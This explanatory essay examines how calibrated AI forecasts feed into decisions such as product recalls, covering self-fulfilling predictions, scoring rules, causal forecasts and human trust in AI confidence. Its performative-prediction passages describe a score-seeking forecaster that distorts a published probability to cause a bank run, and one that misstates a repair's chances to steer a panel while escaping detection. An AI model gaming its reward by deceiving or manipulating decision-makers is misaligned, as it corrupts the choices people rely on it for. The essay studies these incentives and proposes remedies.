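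Sometimes nobody can learn the outcome without taking the action. If products are examined only after a recall, an audit means recalling a product that the panel would rather leave on sale. At a probability of 0.05, this adds an average of 0.50 to the panel's loss. Leaving a product rated 0.90 on sale to see what happens would add an average of 8. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, cites a proof that a decider can elicit accurate forecasts about every option by giving each of them some chance of being chosen, but objects that people often can't commit to taking an option if it is bad enough. A panel could reasonably experiment only near its threshold, where a wrong action adds little to its loss, and accept that it will learn less about probabilities further away.

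### When the forecast changes the outcome

The panel's decision cannot change what caused a past injury, which is a good reason to ask about causes. The fact-finder's number could still sway the investigators, which would make it look more accurate than it was, so they should reach their findings without seeing it. But the panel's decision can change future events. If the panel asks whether a product will injure someone else within a year, and recalls the product because of the answer, the recall makes another injury less likely.

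Doctors have this problem whenever they use a risk model to choose treatments. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only those predicted to survive longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

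Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive for six months. Without it, 60 with slow tumours and 20 with fast ones survive that long.

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (all treated) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
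| After the model (only slow tumours treated) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, rises. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was a success. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, without any extreme assumptions about the treatment. A model that helps patients can also appear to get worse at ranking them. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of these patients have one, and the AUROC falls.

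A calibration check would have shown a problem here, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival for fast tumours and only 20 per cent of those patients survived. But the usual response is to refit the model. It would then predict 20 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital would still withhold the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a model that was calibrated when a hospital treated all its patients alike. They prove that if the model is still calibrated after doctors start acting on it, it has changed treatment only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. The model's predictions stay the same, so it can stay calibrated only if the outcomes do too. For this kind of forecast, unchanged calibration is therefore a sign that using the model did not change outcomes.

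*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a case in which outcomes are both hidden and changed by the decision. A hospital might refuse ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

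Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the decisions instead of the predictions. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers give the model to some caregivers but not others and compare their patients' outcomes. A manufacturer could do the same by giving the fact-finder to randomly chosen recall panels and counting later injuries.

### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out what happens when it does. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if they find the number alarming. The actual probability of a run is then

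f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An honest forecast has to be a *fixed point*, a number that is still right after everyone has read it. Here there are three, and the Brier score doesn't favour any of them over a dishonest alternative:

| Published probability | Actual probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
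| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Lower is better, so a forecaster that cared only about its score would announce a certain run and very nearly cause one.

The general pattern follows from a little calculus. The expected Brier score is p² − 2p × f(p) + f(p). At its lowest point, unless that is at 0 or 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

where f′(p) is how much the actual probability moves per unit of change in the forecast. Suppose raising the forecast by 10 points raises the actual probability by 2, so that f′(p) is 0.2. If the best-scoring forecast is 0.90, the forecaster really believes 0.82. Only a forecast of 0.5, or one with no influence, escapes the distortion.

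For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show that special scoring rules can make the distortion as small as desired. But these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with them might learn very little about the rest of the range. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can remove the distortion. In their toy simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

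A better remedy is to train the model to adjust its forecast while treating outcomes as given, as it does when it learns from past events. This training doesn't reward the model for influencing outcomes. Under suitable conditions, repeating it leads to a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate once people act on it, although the starting forecast may affect whether that is 0.10 or 0.90. According to Hudson, the model could still come to influence outcomes in other ways, for instance if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score or if developers keep whichever model scores best in use.

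### "If we recall it"

The panel could try to avoid the problem by asking for the probability of another injury if it recalls the product and the probability if it doesn't. Both can be perfectly calibrated and still badly mislead the panel. Suppose half of 1,000 products are dangerous, a recall halves the risk for every product, and the panel usually recalls the dangerous ones.

| | Left on sale: further injuries | Recalled: further injuries |
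|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products | 20 of 50 (40%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Safe products | 18 of 450 (4%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| All products | 38 of 500 (7.6%) | 91 of 500 (18.2%) |

A fact-finder that gives probabilities of 0.182 with a recall and 0.076 without one matches the bottom row exactly. These are *conditional* probabilities, which describe the cases in which the panel chose to act, but the panel needs *causal* ones, which describe what acting would do to the case in hand. If the panel treated the conditional probabilities as causal, it would conclude that recalls more than double the risk.

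*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, makes this argument against futarchy, a proposal to base decisions on prediction markets whose bets are cancelled unless the decision goes a certain way. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. A market in "deaths, given high vitamin D" would reflect the 56 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, replies that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of conditional probability, and that traders will settle on the most profitable estimate. But he has also warned that prices can mislead when the people deciding know something that the traders don't.

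That warning suggests the panel can trust an "if" probability when the fact-finder has read everything that influences the panel's choice and answers for this product rather than for products in general. The choice then reveals nothing more about the danger. For a dangerous product in the table, the fact-finder would correctly give 0.20 and 0.40. If the choice also depends on an engineer's private suspicion, the panel can no longer rely on these probabilities.

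A forecaster can also use "if" probabilities to steer the choice. Hudson retells an example with two actions, the first with a 50 per cent chance of success and the second with 25 per cent. Suppose they are two ways to repair a faulty hinge, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both chances honestly, the panel picks the first repair and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it rates the first repair at 0.20 and the second honestly at 0.25, the panel picks the second, and the expected score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56. The score is higher because the second repair's outcome is easier to predict, and the lie goes undetected because the panel never tries the first repair.

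Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the panel towards a predictable repair, because that makes the other forecaster's job easier too. Hudson proves that if the panel believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, it chooses the best action in every equilibrium. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments so far have used only a toy environment.

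Some companies already sell conditional forecasts by AI. Testing whether such forecasts get causes right is hard, because each situation happens only once. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to get around this. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, such as whether a country declares war, and replay each version many times. With 1,000 replays of each version, they would know the effect of the war on any yes-or-no outcome to within about 4 percentage points. They could then compare how well an AI answers plain, conditional and causal questions about the same games. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the differences between the three kinds of question should be larger there.

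### Checks that need no outcomes

If a product burned to ash, no audit or replay will show whether it was defective. The panel can still check whether the fact-finder's probabilities are consistent with each other. The probability of a defect and the probability of no defect must add to 1. The probability that the hinge was faulty *and* caused the injury can't exceed the probability that it was faulty.

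Failing such a test matters because the wording of a question can then determine the decision. Suppose the fact-finder gives a probability of 0.08 when the panel asks whether a defect caused the injury, and 0.85 when the panel asks, in a separate session, whether something else did. The first answer means leaving the product on sale, while the second implies a 0.15 probability of a defect and so a recall.

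A failed test also sets a minimum for the calibration error, even when no outcomes are known. Suppose the fact-finder gives 0.6 to "defect" and 0.6 to "no defect" across a set of cases, and defects caused a fraction q of the injuries. Its calibration errors are then |0.6 − q| and |0.6 − (1 − q)|, which add up to at least 0.2 whatever q is. In general, the ECEs for a claim and its opposite add up to at least the amount by which the average sum of the two probabilities differs from 1.

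In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) turned rules like these into a set of tests called CoherenceBench. One test pairs a two-step question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with an easier version that names the director and asks only for the birthplace. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the easier one, so confidence should never be lower on the easier version. They asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters each question 16 times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. On 31 per cent of the questions, confidence was lower for the easier version.

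Some of these reversals may be chance, because 16 answers give only a rough measure of agreement. Matta and colleagues argue against this explanation because inconsistencies grew with more samples, but they found that growth in sensitivity to rewording, which is a different test. They acknowledge that agreement may also be a poor measure of what the model believes, but a panel that uses agreement as its probability has a problem either way.

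The model's stated confidence broke the rule only 4.9 per cent of the time, but this was because it was nearly always close to 1 and so rarely fell. In another test, the model gave several different answers to the same factual question. Its confidence in them added up to about 6 on average, although at most one answer could be right and the total should not have exceeded 1.

According to the abstract, common ways of reducing calibration error left violations like these unchanged, but the detailed results are more mixed. Asking a small Llama model to think step by step lowered its calibration error by 22 per cent and brought its confidence in two-step questions 41 per cent closer to what the rules of probability require. Preference training of a larger Llama model lowered the calibration error slightly but made the same inconsistency 15 per cent worse.

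A fact-finder could pass every test and still give inaccurate probabilities. If it gives each product a 0.9 probability of a defect and a 0.1 probability of none, its answers are coherent even if defects cause one injury in twenty. It could also pass by subtracting its earlier answer from 1, so the panel should ask the two questions in separate sessions.

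## Does a calibrated number leave the value judgement with people?

Philosophers were already arguing in the 1950s about whether scientists could report how probable something is and leave other people to judge how bad a mistake would be.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's answer

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought they could not. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have ordinary human biases. Rudner found this weak, because an opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that bias is a failure to do science properly. His own argument is about a step inside science:

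1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no faults. In the fourth step, the threshold rule is that the recall panel must be more than 90 per cent sure that a product is sound before leaving it on sale.

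Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists must make value judgements if their job is to accept hypotheses, but he denied that this is their job. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. A doctor might refuse to give it to children unless the chance were below 0.1 per cent, while a vet might give it to monkeys at anything below 10 per cent. Accepting the batch as safe would then be wrong for the doctor, and rejecting it would be wrong for the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the probability and let each decide.

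Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that a scientist who settles on a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and so must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replied briefly that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. He still counted the objection among the strongest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

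Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for a single number from an AI. A language model can compute a probability of 0.05 from an injury report without accepting any hypothesis about that number. But before the panel can rely on it, someone has to accept that the true rate among cases the model scores at 0.05 is close enough to 5%, and the evidence for that is never complete either.

In the audit of 200 reports rated 0.05, the fact-finder passes if no more than 12 of the injuries trace to a defect. Raising the limit to 15 would increase the chance of passing from 80 per cent to about 96 per cent for a fact-finder with a true rate of 5 per cent, and from 3 per cent to about 14 per cent for one with a true rate of 10 per cent. The choice of limit depends on whether it is worse to reject a good fact-finder or to trust a bad one. Rudner's own formal example was the same kind of choice, that of a significance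 level for a statistical test.

### Values that enter before the probability

Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extends the argument to earlier choices, such as which method to use, how to record observations and which background assumptions to make. A mistake in any of these choices can harm someone.

Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting unclear slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, and counting them as healthy could lead to rules that are too weak. One of the later readings, which industry sponsored, helped weaken water standards in Maine. For Douglas, values affect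 how much evidence a pathologist should demand before calling an unclear slide cancerous or healthy, but they aren't evidence about what the slide shows.

Douglas gives two answers to the suggestion that scientists could record the unclear slides as unclear and carry the uncertainty through to the final probability. First, sometimes nobody knows how large the uncertainty is, as when death certificates give the wrong cause for rare cancers. Second, any estimate of the uncertainty could itself be wrong, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough, as Rudner argued.

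The second answer is correct, but it matters less when little is left to judge. If two reasonable ways of recording the data produce numbers that differ by 0.005, choosing the worse one increases the recall panel's loss by at most 0.05 per case. The choice matters much more when it moves a number far across the threshold.

### Three choices for the recall panel

Defining "caused by a defect" can involve a value judgement. Suppose 200 people were hurt by the same model of blender. In 12 cases the blender broke. In another 18 it worked as designed, but it had no guard over the blades and the user put a hand in while it was running. Defects caused 6 per cent of the injuries if a missing guard doesn't count as a defect, and 15 per cent if it does.

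A fact-finder trained on either definition could be perfectly calibrated, giving 0.06 under the first and 0.15 under the second. The panel would leave the blender on sale at 0.06 and recall it at 0.15. A calibration test can't settle which definition is right, because the outcomes in the test depend on the definition. The disagreement is about whether a manufacturer should protect people from their own carelessness. The fact-finder can leave this judgement to the panel by reporting both numbers.

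Someone also has to decide when to stop investigating. Suppose the fact-finder gives each product in a group a probability of 0.08. The panel leaves them on sale, with an expected loss of 0.72 each. A laboratory test would divide the group into two equal halves with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.14. The panel would then recall the second half, and the average loss across the whole group would fall to (0.18 + 0.86)/2 = 0.52. The test is worth doing if it costs less than the difference, 0.20 per product.

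If a panel gives a missed defect a weight of 4, the threshold is 0.2, and the test is worth nothing because neither result could change the decision. All three probabilities are calibrated, so calibration can't determine when to stop gathering evidence. A model that searches the records and stops when it has read enough makes that judgement for the panel.

The third choice is how finely to report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion, partly by considering the form in which advisers must communicate their results. Whoever picks the rounding decides which panels can use the numbers. Rounding down to a multiple of 0.05 suits the recall panel, but a panel with a threshold of 0.01 couldn't use the results, because 0.002 and 0.02 both become 0.

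Jeffrey's arrangement still achieves most of what he wanted, because the panel decides how much worse a missed defect is than an unnecessary recall, which is the largest value judgement. But the supplier will make the smaller value judgements unless the panel does. The supplier should therefore publish the definition, the stopping rule and the rounding, and the panel should choose any of them that could change its decision.

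### How people judge an AI's answer

Jeffrey also assumed that the doctor and the vet would use the probability sensibly. Most people who consult a chatbot don't see a probability and have to judge from the text how much to trust it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report experiments in which 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities, which the participants did not see, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Their estimates were also mostly too high on multiple-choice questions.

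Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether the model's answers were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People did take these phrases into account. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's token probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

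However, the participants' own answers were no more accurate in those cases. Most of them didn't know the subjects. They kept the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has a better option. The recall panel usually has one, because it can order a recall or an investigation without knowing what caused the injury.

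People may also stop noticing that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. A repeat of the experiment found 44 and 3 per cent.

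In the second experiment, people's average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when they could consult the AI, while the share of questions they got right fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the third experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were at least 50 per cent sure. Without the AI, they declined 41 per cent of the questions and got 27 per cent right, which works out at a loss of about half a cent per question. With the AI, they declined 8 per cent, got 16 per cent right and lost about 6 cents per question. Saying "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. The effect was much the same in the last experiment, where participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

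An AI that is nearly always wrong is an extreme case. Declining less often would be sensible with a reliable AI, but Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people would then decline too rarely. The participants also received an answer rather than a probability.

### What a number adds

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of describing an AI's reliability. They asked 272 people to predict whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80 per cent of the cases, and people learned after each decision whether they had been right.

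| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Their advantage was small, given that anyone who copied every one of the AI's answers would have scored 80 per cent. The recall panel needs a number for the case it is deciding. An expected calibration error is an overall figure, like the 80 per cent, so quoting it to the panel would probably do little for individual decisions.

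Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw lessons for doctors from the same experiment. They recommend showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, and call this especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original results don't support this well. Showing the AI's confidence in the current case helped at least as much, and when the AI was confidently wrong, both kinds of information made people more likely to follow it than seeing only its answer did.

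Other experiments also find modest effects. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that seeing an AI's prediction made people much more accurate, and that seeing its uncertainty about the case improved their accuracy a little further. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect depended on the quality of the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 5.8 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong.

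With practice, people can learn to use even a badly calibrated number. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its confidence in that judgement. The two colours were equally common, so the confidence was the only clue to whether the AI would count as right. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out.

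| The AI's confidence | Correct guesses, first 10 trials | Correct guesses, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In Li and Steyvers's explanation of the learning, people convert the stated probability using a straight line on the log-odds scale, the same formula as Platt scaling, and adjust the line a little after each result. At the start, the average line turned a stated 50 per cent into about 65 per cent and a stated 10 per cent into about 29 per cent. Fifty trials were enough for most people to correct the line, except in the reversed condition, where 44 per cent never properly learned.

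The recall panel can't count on learning this way. The participants finished in about nine minutes, but with fifty settled cases a year, the panel would need a year to get the same practice and would learn each result long after making the decision. Learned corrections also cause errors when the model changes. Someone who has learned to treat an overconfident model's 0.75 as an even chance will misread that number once the supplier recalibrates the model, unless the supplier tells her about the change.

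These experiments don't test the job that Jeffrey gave to the doctor and the vet, which is to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Behzad and colleagues, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Li and Steyvers all counted every wrong answer equally, so participants didn't have to do this. Hullman and colleagues object to judging decisions by such scores. A doctor can be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, and a sensible decision can still turn out badly by chance. The experiments are good evidence about whether people can tell when to believe an AI, but very little evidence about whether people use their own judgement of how bad each mistake would be when they act on a probability.

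### Turning the number into words

A chatbot may also put a probability into words, as intelligence analysts do. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models 100 numerical estimates of the same risk, such as a flood, cancer or a disappointing bet. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the estimate was.

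Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. For likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. The others, mostly small open models, scored lower. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, which rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the estimates. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", even when the prompt gave them the exact figures.

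A model could put the phrases in the right order and still use each one for the wrong range of probabilities, so the researchers also compared the phrases with experts' scales. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by an average of 0.08, and most other models' by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01.

An error of 0.08 is small for many purposes but nearly as large as the recall panel's threshold. The weak results for certainty also matter, because weak evidence for a probability of 0.08 is a reason to investigate further, even though it doesn't change the panel's immediate decision. The simplest remedy for the error is to give the panel the number itself.

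### Good numbers, bad decisions

A calibrated number can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the fact-finder gives a group of products a 0.30 probability of a defect, and 30 per cent of them are defective. A panel member says that the product is probably not to blame, and the panel leaves them all on sale. The panel then loses 2.00 more per product than it would have with a recall. The calibration error is zero, so all the extra loss comes from acting as though the threshold for a recall were 0.5. By contrast, most of Li and Steyvers's participants made good decisions with overconfident numbers.

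Calibration and sound use are therefore separate requirements, and a supplier who meets a calibration standard has not ensured that the panel will use the number soundly. The panel can make its use of the number testable by writing down how serious each mistake would be before it sees the fact-finder's number. An auditor can then compare each decision with the one that follows from that record and the number, and ask for a reason wherever they differ. A good reason might be an engineer's evidence that the fact-finder never saw. This check can start with the first decision because it doesn't depend on finding out what caused the injury.
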